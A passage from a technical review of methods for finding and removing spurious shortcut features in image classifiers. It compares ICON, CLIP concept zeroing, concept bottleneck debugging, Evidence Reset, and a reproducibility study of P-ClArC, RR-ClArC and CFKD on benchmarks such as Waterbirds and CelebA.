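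3. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs and divide by the total variance. Report whatever is left over as unexplained.

If lenses and melanoma usually occur together, the variance they share is attributed to whichever has the larger weight, so a concept that merely occurs alongside something more important gets little credit.

Rane and colleagues audited all ten networks on the same images, in which 10% of the melanoma cases had a lens. They scaled each method's scores so that those for the nine artifacts and nine classes added up to 100%. ICON's score for the lens in the network's output rose from about 0% in the network trained without lenses to 43% in the one trained with the most. The clean network and the 40% network both represented the lens in early layers, since it was visible in the test images. The clean network filtered it out in later layers, while the 40% network kept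 it through to the prediction.

They then looked for false alarms by auditing the clean network, which had never seen a lens in training. In the audit images, they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%, although the network hadn't changed. The CAV-based scores stayed high and fluctuated.

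In another test, researchers added timestamps to some of the lens images and used a network that had learned the lens but had never seen timestamps. ICON again stayed below 1%. The score based on a pattern-based CAV stayed at about 9%, and the score based on a filter-based CAV varied between 0.5% and 11%. A pattern-based CAV may be the better direction to project out, but it does not show whether the classifier relies on the concept.

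The right answer in both tests for false alarms was zero, so they favour a method that tends to give little credit. ICON's rule could also miss a real shortcut if the class label is strongly correlated with it and has the larger weight. The test with increasing reliance does not rule this out, because the correlation between lens and melanoma in the audited images was only 0.30. A harder test would audit a network that relies on the lens, using images in which nearly every melanoma has one.

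In a simulation, Rane and colleagues trained 90 networks on artificial images generated from known causes, including two confounders that influenced both the image and its label. They measured each method's error on a scale from 0 (exactly the right shares) to 1. In the two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 against 0.15.

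ICON considers only concepts that someone has listed and labelled, and it can underestimate a concept that the network represents nonlinearly. It is an auditing method, and the experiments did not use it to remove anything. Rane and colleagues leave open whether changing a network along the directions ICON finds would cause less unintended damage than using CAVs.

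## Tests on birds, cars and faces with labelled groups

Because a planted box or timestamp looks much the same in every picture, researchers also test suppression on photographs with labelled spurious features that vary from image to image, such as lakes and streets. The usual score is worst-group accuracy.

### Three benchmarks

Waterbirds combines birds cut out of one photograph collection, CUB, with landscapes from another, Places. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the number of training images in each group:

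| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In each class, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The test set has a more even mix.

UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues built for their work on multiple shortcuts, has two spurious features in each image, the background and a second object. The classifier must tell urban cars from country cars. According to *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026), each feature independently matches the class in 95% of the 8,000 training images. Both match in about 90% of images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 images. The 1,000 test images cover eight groups, one for each combination of car, background and object.

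CelebA consists of ordinary portraits, so researchers can't swap its spurious feature as cleanly as they can swap a pasted background. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, but the spurious feature varies. Sagawa and colleagues used gender, while Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used eyeglasses in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA therefore refers to different groups in different papers.

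In the worst group, the spurious feature is usually associated with the wrong class, so accuracy on that group mainly measures how often the classifier is right despite that feature. It does not measure how the classifier's score for a particular bird would change if the background were different.

A higher score also does not prove that a method has removed anything. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) applied whitening, the rescaling step in LEACE, to representations before training a linear head on them. Whitening is normally reversible, so it loses no information, but it significantly raised both worst-group accuracy and average accuracy over groups on Waterbirds and CelebA. The proposed explanation is that the head then relies less on the simplest features, which are often but not always the spurious ones.

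Methods that do not suppress concepts score highly on these benchmarks. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA for CPT, a 2024 method that uses group labels. Such methods often depend on the few mismatched training images. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removing the 240 mismatched images from Waterbirds lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 27.6%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% without those images, using a method that first makes the representation insensitive to backgrounds.

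### Separating birds from backgrounds in a frozen representation

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried to remove the background from image representations without fine-tuning the networks on Waterbirds. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the larger RegNetY, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images. They froze each network and trained only a linear head.

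With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 60.2%. The researchers also trained heads on part of the test set, with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, to estimate how well a linear head could do. These heads reached 82.9% on the rest of the test set. The representation therefore contained much more useful information about the birds than the head trained on biased data used.

They first tried deleting individual numbers from the representation, using an outline of the bird in every training image. For each number, they measured how strongly it depended on each pixel, then subtracted the average for the background from the average for the bird. They kept the highest-scoring numbers and trained a new head on them. Keeping 100 of ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%, about a third of the way to 82.9%. In DINOv2, keeping 100 numbers lowered it from 88.5% to 79.8%.

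Even with the background labelled and every bird outlined, removing the background feature was not straightforward, because many numbers in the representation respond to both bird and background. ResNet-50's numbers separate the two to some extent. When the researchers randomly rotated its representation, which mixes the numbers without losing information, selecting the best 300 numbers gave only 55.8%.

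A linear head could predict both the bird and the background well, so Darbinyan and colleagues supposed that a linear map could separate them. They trained a linear autoencoder, which converts the representation z into three vectors and then reconstructs z from them:

- z_y must predict the class.
- z_c must predict the background.
- z_n holds whatever else the reconstruction needs.

The training loss is

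L = CE(ŷ, y) + CE(ĉ, c) + 10‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 HSIC(z_y, z_c)

The two CE terms are the cross-entropy losses for predicting the class y and the background c. The third term penalises differences between z and its reconstruction ẑ. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly z_y and z_c depend on each other.

Bird type and background are correlated in the original images, so this penalty could remove information needed to classify the birds, as LEACE does on biased data. The researchers therefore repeated images from the smaller groups until all four groups were equally common, which meant using each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 62 times.

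They then discarded z_c and z_n and trained a head on z_y. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Input to the head | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Numbers selected with bird outlines | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| z_y | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| 20 main directions of z_y | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Full representation, balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

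The fourth row adds principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which z_y varies most. The reasoning is that the encoder shrinks directions related to the background, so the largest remaining variation should concern the birds. The same step lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3% when applied to the original ResNet-50 representation, because the background is one of the main ways the pictures differ.

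The autoencoder closed most of the gap, but it needed a group label for every training image. Those labels also make it possible to train a head directly on the repeated images. The comparison does not include such a head, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from separating the features rather than balancing the groups. Joint subspace estimation also did well on Waterbirds, but with a fine-tuned network and a weaker correlation.

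The choice of network mattered as much as the correction. DINOv2 without correction beat the corrected ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether newer encoders use this shortcut much.

### Setting concept coefficients to zero in CLIP

CLIP can classify birds without a trained head. It is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and a matching caption have similar vectors. To classify a bird, one compares its picture's vector with the vectors for "a landbird" and "a waterbird" and picks the phrase with the closer vector.

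Zhao and colleagues write each image vector as an approximate sum of 50 concept vectors:

x ≈ α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + … + α₅₀C₅₀

The researchers derive the concept vectors from the images alone. After some rescaling, singular value decomposition finds the 50 directions that best account for the data. Varimax then rotates these directions so that each image has a few large coefficients and many small ones. To interpret a concept, the researchers rank short descriptions of birds on various backgrounds by how well each matches it. If the top descriptions share a background but name different birds, they treat the concept as spurious and set its coefficient α to zero in every image.

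The concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so setting coefficients to zero is the same as projecting out several CAVs with a reference point of zero, apart from the rescaling. The method differs in that it doesn't require images labelled by background, and it also discards whatever lies outside the 50 concepts in CLIP's 512-dimensional space. To measure the effect of that loss separately, Zhao and colleagues also tested vectors rebuilt from all 50 concepts. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

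| Image vector | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 / 38.1 | 81.2 / 74.2 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5 / 39.0 | 78.1 / 74.9 |
| Rebuilt without spurious concepts | 89.6 / 60.7 | 82.6 / 75.1 |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the 22.6-point gain in worst-group accuracy came from removing the spurious concepts. Average accuracy also rose, but the worst group still trailed it by 28.9 points. On CelebA, removing the eyeglasses concepts added only 0.2 points to the worst-group accuracy of the rebuilt vectors. The original gap between the worst group and the average was 7 points, so there was little for the method to correct.

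Unlike the trained heads, the classifier in this version of Waterbirds was not trained on the dataset's 4,795 training images, so its reliance on backgrounds must come from CLIP's own training data or from the chosen phrases. The "water" in "waterbird" may by itself make the classifier more likely to assign pictures of lakes to that class.

### Removing flagged concepts and retraining

A concept bottleneck model is easier to edit. It scores an image on a list of concepts that people can interpret, and a simple layer, usually linear, predicts the class from those scores alone. Deleting a concept's score from that layer removes the concept.

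*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested whether this is enough, using two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, which it represents as typical image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score images on 10 to 30 phrases, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "harbor". Six people reviewed the concepts learned on Waterbirds and flagged those that seemed spurious. For CelebA, a language model flagged them instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

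| Model | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 25.8% | 8.7% |
| After removal | 74.4% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| After removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 22.2% |
| After removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra write that removal can fail because the remaining concepts may still carry some of the removed information, and because the model may have relied so heavily on the flagged concepts that it cannot classify well without them. They suspect that Post-hoc CBM suffered more because its short list had led it to neglect useful concepts.

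Ordinary retraining did not solve this, because the training images still paired birds with their usual backgrounds. After users removed the background concepts, Post-hoc CBM learned to rely on others. "Water" became one of its top five concepts for waterbirds, and "bamboo" became one for landbirds.

CBDebug, the method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, changes the training data instead. It records each training image's scores on the flagged concepts and makes a second copy of these records with the class labels shuffled. A classifier then learns to tell the two copies apart. If it gives an image's original record a probability p of being from the shuffled copy, the image receives the weight

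u = p / (1 − p)

CBDebug gives large weights to combinations that are rare in the real data. If the flagged concepts identified the background perfectly, each waterbird on land would receive a weight of about 14.7 and each waterbird on water about 0.27. The weighted waterbirds would then have the same mix of backgrounds as the landbirds. CBDebug also blends pictures of flagged concepts into images with low weights, for example blending bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

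Most of the gain in Post-hoc CBM came from reweighting. Without the blended images, worst-group accuracy was 55.6% on Waterbirds and 53.3% on CelebA, slightly higher than with them. The flagged concepts were therefore more useful as estimated group labels than as features to delete. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six debugging sessions for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. On CelebA, CBDebug lowered average accuracy over the groups from 76.2% to 68.7%.

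### How a cue spreads through the network

A concept removed from one layer may already have affected other features before that layer. Wang and Lu test for this by following a cue through every stage of a network. They pair each image with a copy that differs only in the cue, and run both through the same classifier. In Waterbirds, the copy shows the same bird on the opposite kind of background. In UrbanCars, it has either the opposite background or no second object. They keep a pair only if the change lowers the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5.

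The test relies on position information, which most layers preserve. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a layer computes a list of numbers for each cell of a grid laid over the image. A vision transformer, here ViT-B/16, does the same for each square patch and also has a "class token" that collects information from the whole image.

Let δ(u) be the difference between the two runs at position u. Locality is the share of the total difference that lies where the cue was:

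locality = (sum of ‖δ(u)‖ over the cue's positions) / (sum of ‖δ(u)‖ over all positions)

Locality measures where the difference lies, but not whether it affects the prediction. For that, Wang and Lu replace part of the representation, one layer at a time:

1. Run the original image up to the chosen layer.
2. At the cue's positions, replace the numbers with those from the changed copy.
3. Leave all other positions alone and run the remaining layers.

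Withdrawability is the drop in the original class's score caused by the replacement, divided by the drop from changing the cue in the image itself. Suppose the score is 6 for the original image and 2 for the changed copy. If replacement at an early layer gives 2.4, withdrawability is 3.6/4 = 0.9, so the replacement removes most of the cue's effect. If replacement at a late layer gives 5.6, withdrawability is only 0.1.

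Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" once its withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive layers. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of pairs, depending on the network and dataset, and its median starting point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In 80% to 89% of the pairs that showed both lock-in and a lasting fall in locality, locality fell to half its initial value before lock-in began. The cue's effect therefore usually spreads before it becomes impossible to undo at the original position.

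Some loss of withdrawability is inevitable because a standard vision transformer predicts the class from the class token, which the test never replaces. Replacing the patches after the last layer therefore can't change the prediction. The informative result is how early the loss occurs.

ResNet-50 instead averages over all positions before its linear head. At the last layer, withdrawability therefore equals the share of the score change that comes from the cue's own positions. A value below 0.2 there would mean that more than 80% of the background's effect reaches the head through the bird's positions, which would be surprising because the background usually fills most of the picture.

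Several checks support the general pattern. Replacing random positions did not reproduce it, nor did swapping one land background for another. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. Images that had locked in early still tended to do so when the researchers chose the new backgrounds differently, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

### Evidence Reset

Evidence Reset, Wang and Lu's correction method, edits images at a layer before lock-in. During training, it selects the layer with the highest value of (1 − locality) × withdrawability, where the cue has begun to spread but an edit still works. A small network learns to predict this layer from the image and a mask of the cue. A second network learns to fill in the cue's positions from their surroundings, as if the cue were absent. The classifier stays frozen, and the method can leave an image uncorrected.

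The main comparison is with the same reset applied at one fixed layer for all images. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Correction | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 77.0% | 45.8% | 49.6% |
| Group DRO | 90.4% | 91.6% | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Reset at depth 0.10 | 87.6% | 88.5% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
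| Reset at depth 0.50 | 90.3% | 91.8% | 72.1% | 74.9% |
| Reset at depth 0.67 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| Reset at depth 0.83 | 85.7% | 87.8% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Reset at depth 0.92 | 81.9% | 83.6% | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| Best fixed layer | 90.6% | 92.2% | 72.5% | 75.3% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.1% | 94.5% | 76.0% | 78.6% |

Choosing a layer for each image scored 2.3 to 3.5 points higher than using the best fixed layer. Avoiding very late layers mattered more, since a reset at depth 0.92 scored 8.6 to 10.8 points lower than one at the best fixed layer.

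Wang and Lu also measured the distance between each corrected prediction and the network's prediction for the changed copy, as a fraction of the distance before correction. Averaged over the two networks, this fraction was 0.27 with the best fixed layer and 0.14 with Evidence Reset on Waterbirds, and 0.30 and 0.17 respectively on UrbanCars.

In UrbanCars, the background and a second object both act as shortcuts. Resetting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, averaged over the networks, but slightly increased reliance on the second object. Resetting the background and then the object raised worst-group accuracy to 80.1%.

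The exact figures may be unreliable. An UrbanCars test group has 125 images on average, so a gain of 3.4 points corresponds to about four images. Wang and Lu repeated the training three times with different random seeds, but this does not reduce the uncertainty from the small test groups, because the test images stay the same. The Waterbirds figures are inconsistent. In a separate test of inaccurate masks, Evidence Reset scored 85.4% with exact masks, well below the 93.1% and 94.5% in the main results.

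The choice of background in the changed copies may also inflate the gain. For a landbird on water, the reset learns to match the network's prediction for the same bird on land, where the background favours the correct answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the method also worked on ImageNet-9, a test with nine broad object classes, where the copies had random backgrounds. There, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on randomly chosen backgrounds from 58.7% to 64.7%.

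The biggest practical obstacle to using Evidence Reset is that it needs a mask for every new image. On Waterbirds, a mask of the background is equivalent to an outline of the bird. When the mask left out patches covering 40% of the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.7%.

### Consequences for projecting at a late layer

Researchers usually project out a concept near the end of the network, well after the typical point of lock-in. Such a projection may still work, because just before the head it acts on the whole representation and can remove an effect that has spread from the background to the bird's position. The main test in *Inference Dynamics* replaces image regions rather than erasing a direction, so it does not show that late projections must fail.

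However, it can do so only if the effect still lies along the estimated direction. If the background has changed how the network represents the bird itself in different ways in different pictures, no single direction will capture the change.

Wang and Lu provide some evidence on this in a smaller comparison with INLP and LEACE. They estimated the directions from images balanced by class and cue, and used validation to choose one layer for each network and dataset. The table shows averages over both networks and over Waterbirds and UrbanCars. The linear probe measures how well the cue can be detected just before the head, where chance is 50%.

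| Correction | Probe accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 61.8% | 1.00 |
| INLP at the cue's positions | 51.8% | 81.8% | 0.31 |
| LEACE at the cue's positions | 50.9% | 82.6% | 0.28 |
| LEACE at all positions | 50.4% | 82.1% | 0.27 |
| Reset at the best fixed layer | 57.0% | 82.7% | 0.29 |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7% | 85.6% | 0.16 |

After LEACE, the probe could barely detect the cue, yet the distance between the predictions and those for the changed copies was still more than a quarter of its original size. Making a concept linearly undetectable therefore did not remove all its influence. But LEACE did about as well as a reset at one fixed layer, and it did not need a second network to reconstruct the missing region.

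LEACE also did much better here than in the experiment by Holstege and colleagues, where it scored lower on Waterbirds than removing nothing. Balancing the images used to estimate the direction probably explains much of the difference, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

Wang and Lu varied the depth systematically only for resets. Their results are a reason to try projecting at a middle layer as well as at the last one, but they do not show that the middle layer would work better.

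## An independent comparison with few training images

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a reproducibility study that applied P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and three rival methods to the same biased classifiers. Two of the rivals, Group DRO and last-layer reweighting (DFR), retrain a classifier using group labels. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), got the best results. Neither author had worked on P-ClArC or RR-ClArC, so the study is an independent check on those two, but both had helped develop CFKD. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) had already reported about half of the comparison, with mostly the same figures.

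### Five datasets

Each dataset has two classes and one spurious feature:

- Squares consists of artificial images of a small red square on a plain background. The class depends on the brightness of the square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling consists of portraits with an added watermark. The task is to tell smiling faces from others, and the spurious feature is how opaque the watermark is.
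- CelebA Blond is the usual hair-colour task on the same portraits without watermarks, with gender as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The images come from two hospitals, one of which produces pinker images than the other, and this tint is the spurious feature.
- Follicles consists of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles from rats. The task is to tell growing follicles from immature ones by their cell layers. The spurious feature is size, because growing follicles are usually larger.

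Background brightness, opacity and size vary continuously, so Delzer and Bender split each at a threshold to get the yes-or-no labels the methods need. For example, every Smiling portrait has a watermark, but only portraits whose watermark is more than half opaque count as having the spurious feature.

For every dataset except Follicles, they made two versions of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. The table shows how many training images each group had.

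| Version | Class A, without feature | Class A, with feature | Class B, without feature | Class B, with feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 392 | 8 | 8 | 392 |
| Asymmetric | 200 | 200 | 392 | 8 |

In the symmetric version, 98% of one class lacks the feature and 98% of the other has it. In the asymmetric version, half of class A has the feature, but almost none of class B does. Each group with 8 training images has 2 validation images. Delzer and Bender kept the datasets this small because medical data is often scarce, and because Group DRO and DFR had done well in studies with hundreds of images in the rare groups. They left Follicles at its natural proportions, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

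They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each version. The network trained on symmetric Squares was 97.5% accurate on the validation images. On a balanced test set, its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%, so it had learned to classify almost entirely by the background.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

CFKD adds training images that break the usual link between class and spurious feature. For each image, an image generator produces counterfactuals, slightly edited copies that the classifier assigns to the other class. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. Suppose the generator makes the watermark on an unsmiling portrait bolder, and the classifier now predicts "smiling". The teacher still sees an unsmiling face, so CFKD adds the edited portrait to the training set with its original label. If the edit has produced a real smile,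 CFKD discards the edited portrait. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals per image, using a diffusion model trained on the same biased data, and retrained the classifier's last layer on the enlarged set.

The teacher can be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used an oracle, a second classifier trained on a balanced version of the data. Bender, Anders and colleagues introduced the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), where they acknowledged that an oracle is unsuitable for real use, since anyone with such balanced data would train on it directly. On an easy task, Squares with a weaker correlation, Bender and colleagues found in 2025 that a human teacher also improved the classifier, though the oracle did best. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the benefit does not come merely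 from having more images.

### Results with true group labels

The table gives average group accuracy on test images, in percent. Every method except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
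| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

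P-ClArC improved all nine classifiers. On the symmetric and asymmetric versions, respectively, it gained 27.5 and 17.1 points on Squares, 14.6 and 6.2 on Smiling, 1.7 and 0.9 on Blond, and 16.8 and 6.1 on Camelyon17. It gained 4.1 points on Follicles. CFKD had the highest accuracy for six of the nine classifiers but made no difference on asymmetric Camelyon17. Delzer and Bender could not determine why, because only an expert could judge whether the edited tissue images were realistic.

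Averaging the gains over all nine rows gives a different ranking for worst group accuracy than for average group accuracy:

| Mean gain in points | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average group accuracy | 10.6 | 14.3 | 19.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Worst group accuracy | 25.7 | 38.3 | 41.2 | 26.1 | 13.6 |

P-ClArC beats Group DRO on average group accuracy but not on the second measure. Its lead comes largely from Squares. Without the two Squares rows, the mean gains are 7.2 points for P-ClArC and 5.8 for Group DRO.

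On symmetric Blond, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy by almost the same amount, but P-ClArC raised worst group accuracy only from 38.2% to 38.8%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 55.8%. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC raised worst group accuracy from 40.6% to 55.8%, but losses in other groups limited the gain in average group accuracy to 0.9 points.

CFKD also looks weaker on Camelyon17 by worst group accuracy. On the symmetric version, it reached 45.9%, compared with 62.6% for P-ClArC and 68.7% for RR-ClArC. On the asymmetric version, CFKD lowered worst group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

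### Why P-ClArC gained more on some datasets

Delzer and Bender's explanation is the complexity of the spurious feature. Background brightness is a single quantity, so eight images may be enough to estimate its direction. Gender shows in beards, make-up, hairstyles and face shape, and eight images of blond men cannot cover all of these variations. The resulting CAV may miss much of the feature or include features relevant to the task.

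Another possibility is that less biased classifiers had less room to improve. The two Blond classifiers started at 72.7% and 76.2%, while the symmetric Squares classifier started at 51.1%. Across the nine rows, the rank correlation between starting accuracy and P-ClArC's gain is −0.83. The paired versions are the clearest evidence, because both versions in a pair have the same spurious feature. In all four pairs, the uncorrected classifier was better on the asymmetric version and P-ClArC gained less there. P-ClArC is thus an exception to Delzer and Bender's statement that the improvements were largely consistent between the two versions.

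Starting accuracy does not fully explain the differences in gain, however. The classifiers for asymmetric Camelyon17 and asymmetric Blond started within a point of each other, yet P-ClArC gained 6.1 points on Camelyon17 and 0.9 on Blond. Dividing each gain by the gap between the starting accuracy and 100% is one way to adjust for different starting points. P-ClArC closed 56% and 54% of this gap on the two versions of Squares, but only 6% and 4% on those of Blond.

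Perfect accuracy may be unattainable on Blond, because some of CelebA's labels are wrong. In Bender and colleagues' 2023 experiments, even an oracle trained on balanced data recognised blond hair with only 91% accuracy. Still, CFKD gained 11.0 points on asymmetric Blond, so there was room for improvement. Some of that gain may have come from something other than removing the shortcut, since Bender and colleagues found in 2025 that CFKD also improved classifiers trained without the intended spurious correlation.

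The two explanations are hard to separate. A complex spurious feature is harder to capture in a CAV, and it is also less likely to become a strong shortcut because networks tend to prefer simple cues. The datasets also differ in their tasks, and five datasets are too few to separate these effects.

A shortage of examples for the CAV is a weaker explanation on the asymmetric versions, because class A had 200 training images with the feature and 200 without there, and Delzer and Bender let their search choose which class to use. On asymmetric Blond, the choice of layer was at least part of the problem. Projecting after the first convolutional layer did best on the validation images, but test accuracy peaked at a middle layer.

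The layer results also count against always projecting near the end of the network. On both versions of Squares, the best place to project was directly after the first convolutional layer. On Blond, the last two or three positions were among the worst. Wang and Lu's results on how cues spread had suggested trying middle layers, and these tests give direct evidence that this can help.

### Group labels from clustered heatmaps

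In practice, true group labels are rarely available. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the copyright tags in PASCAL VOC. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image.
2. Build a graph that links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
3. Use the graph's structure to give each image a few coordinates, so that images with similar heatmaps lie close together.
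4. Find clusters among these points and decide what each cluster has in common.

Ideally, images classified by the watermark form one cluster and images classified by the mouth form another. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels in this comparison, so Delzer and Bender plotted the points in two dimensions and outlined clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could have found the same clusters.

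They obtained usable labels for Follicles, symmetric Smiling, asymmetric Camelyon17 and both versions of Squares. They failed on asymmetric Smiling, symmetric Camelyon17 and both versions of Blond. Their text lists symmetric Smiling as a failure, but this is probably a mistake, because their tables give labels and results for symmetric Smiling and none for asymmetric Smiling.

The labels were nearly perfect on Squares and much worse elsewhere. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling portraits to the group with an opaque watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. Some clusters reflected other features. On Camelyon17, images with a black bar stood out more than those with an unusual tint, and on Blond the portraits clustered by background colour. These features may be real, unplanned shortcuts, but the researchers could not check this without true labels.

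The table compares average group accuracy with the two sources of labels.

| Dataset | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
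| Follicles | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

P-ClArC still improved on the uncorrected classifier in all five cases. RR-ClArC was less reliable and lowered the Follicles classifier's score from 72.5% to 68.8%.

Delzer and Bender know of no broadly applicable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand. Their poor results may be largely due to having only ten images in each rare group. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) clustered heatmaps automatically on the validation sets of larger benchmarks and used the clusters as group labels for DFR. This gave a higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than DFR with true group labels, and came within 2 to 8 points of it on four other datasets, including CelebA with hair colour and gender. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which may also have produced more consistent heatmaps than a small network trained from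 scratch.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender chose the settings that gave the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a group has two images, classifying one more correctly raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

Such a coarse measure is especially risky when there are many versions to choose from. For P-ClArC, the search covered 13 positions in the network, two classes to take examples from, two kinds of CAV and three ways of summarising the representation, or 156 combinations. Some of these will classify the rare validation images correctly by luck. Group DRO and DFR had few settings to tune, so this was less of a risk for them. RR-ClArC had even more settings than P-ClArC, and small changes to them could alter its results drastically.

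Follicles had more images in its rare groups, but the choice of settings still mattered. The search selected a filter-based CAV, which gave P-ClArC 76.6% on the test images. A pattern-based CAV with the same other settings would have given 81.1%, about twice the gain.

The Squares results give a rough idea of how much luck was involved, because SpRAy's labels there were almost identical to the true ones. Switching between the two sets of labels should have changed little, but P-ClArC's accuracy fell by 9.0 points on the asymmetric version and RR-ClArC's rose by 7.2 points on the symmetric one. Differences of a few points between methods in the main table are therefore weak evidence that one is better. The large test sets don't remove this uncertainty, because they give a precise accuracy only for the model that was selected. The Follicles results have the further problem of a small test set.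 Its smallest group should have about 12 images, and four of the five methods had the same worst group accuracy, 66.7%.

### Unequal conditions

The P-ClArC results do not show the effect of projection alone, because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the network after inserting the projection. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected classifier almost ignored the square. Holding the background direction fixed in such a classifier could make it give nearly every image the same answer, which would produce an average group accuracy of 50%. Much of the rise to 78.6% may therefore come from the fine-tuning. In 2023, Bender and colleagues found no improvement from their own version of P-ClArC on portraits with continuously varying watermarks, brightness or colour. The 2026 study gives no results for projection alone that would help explain the difference.

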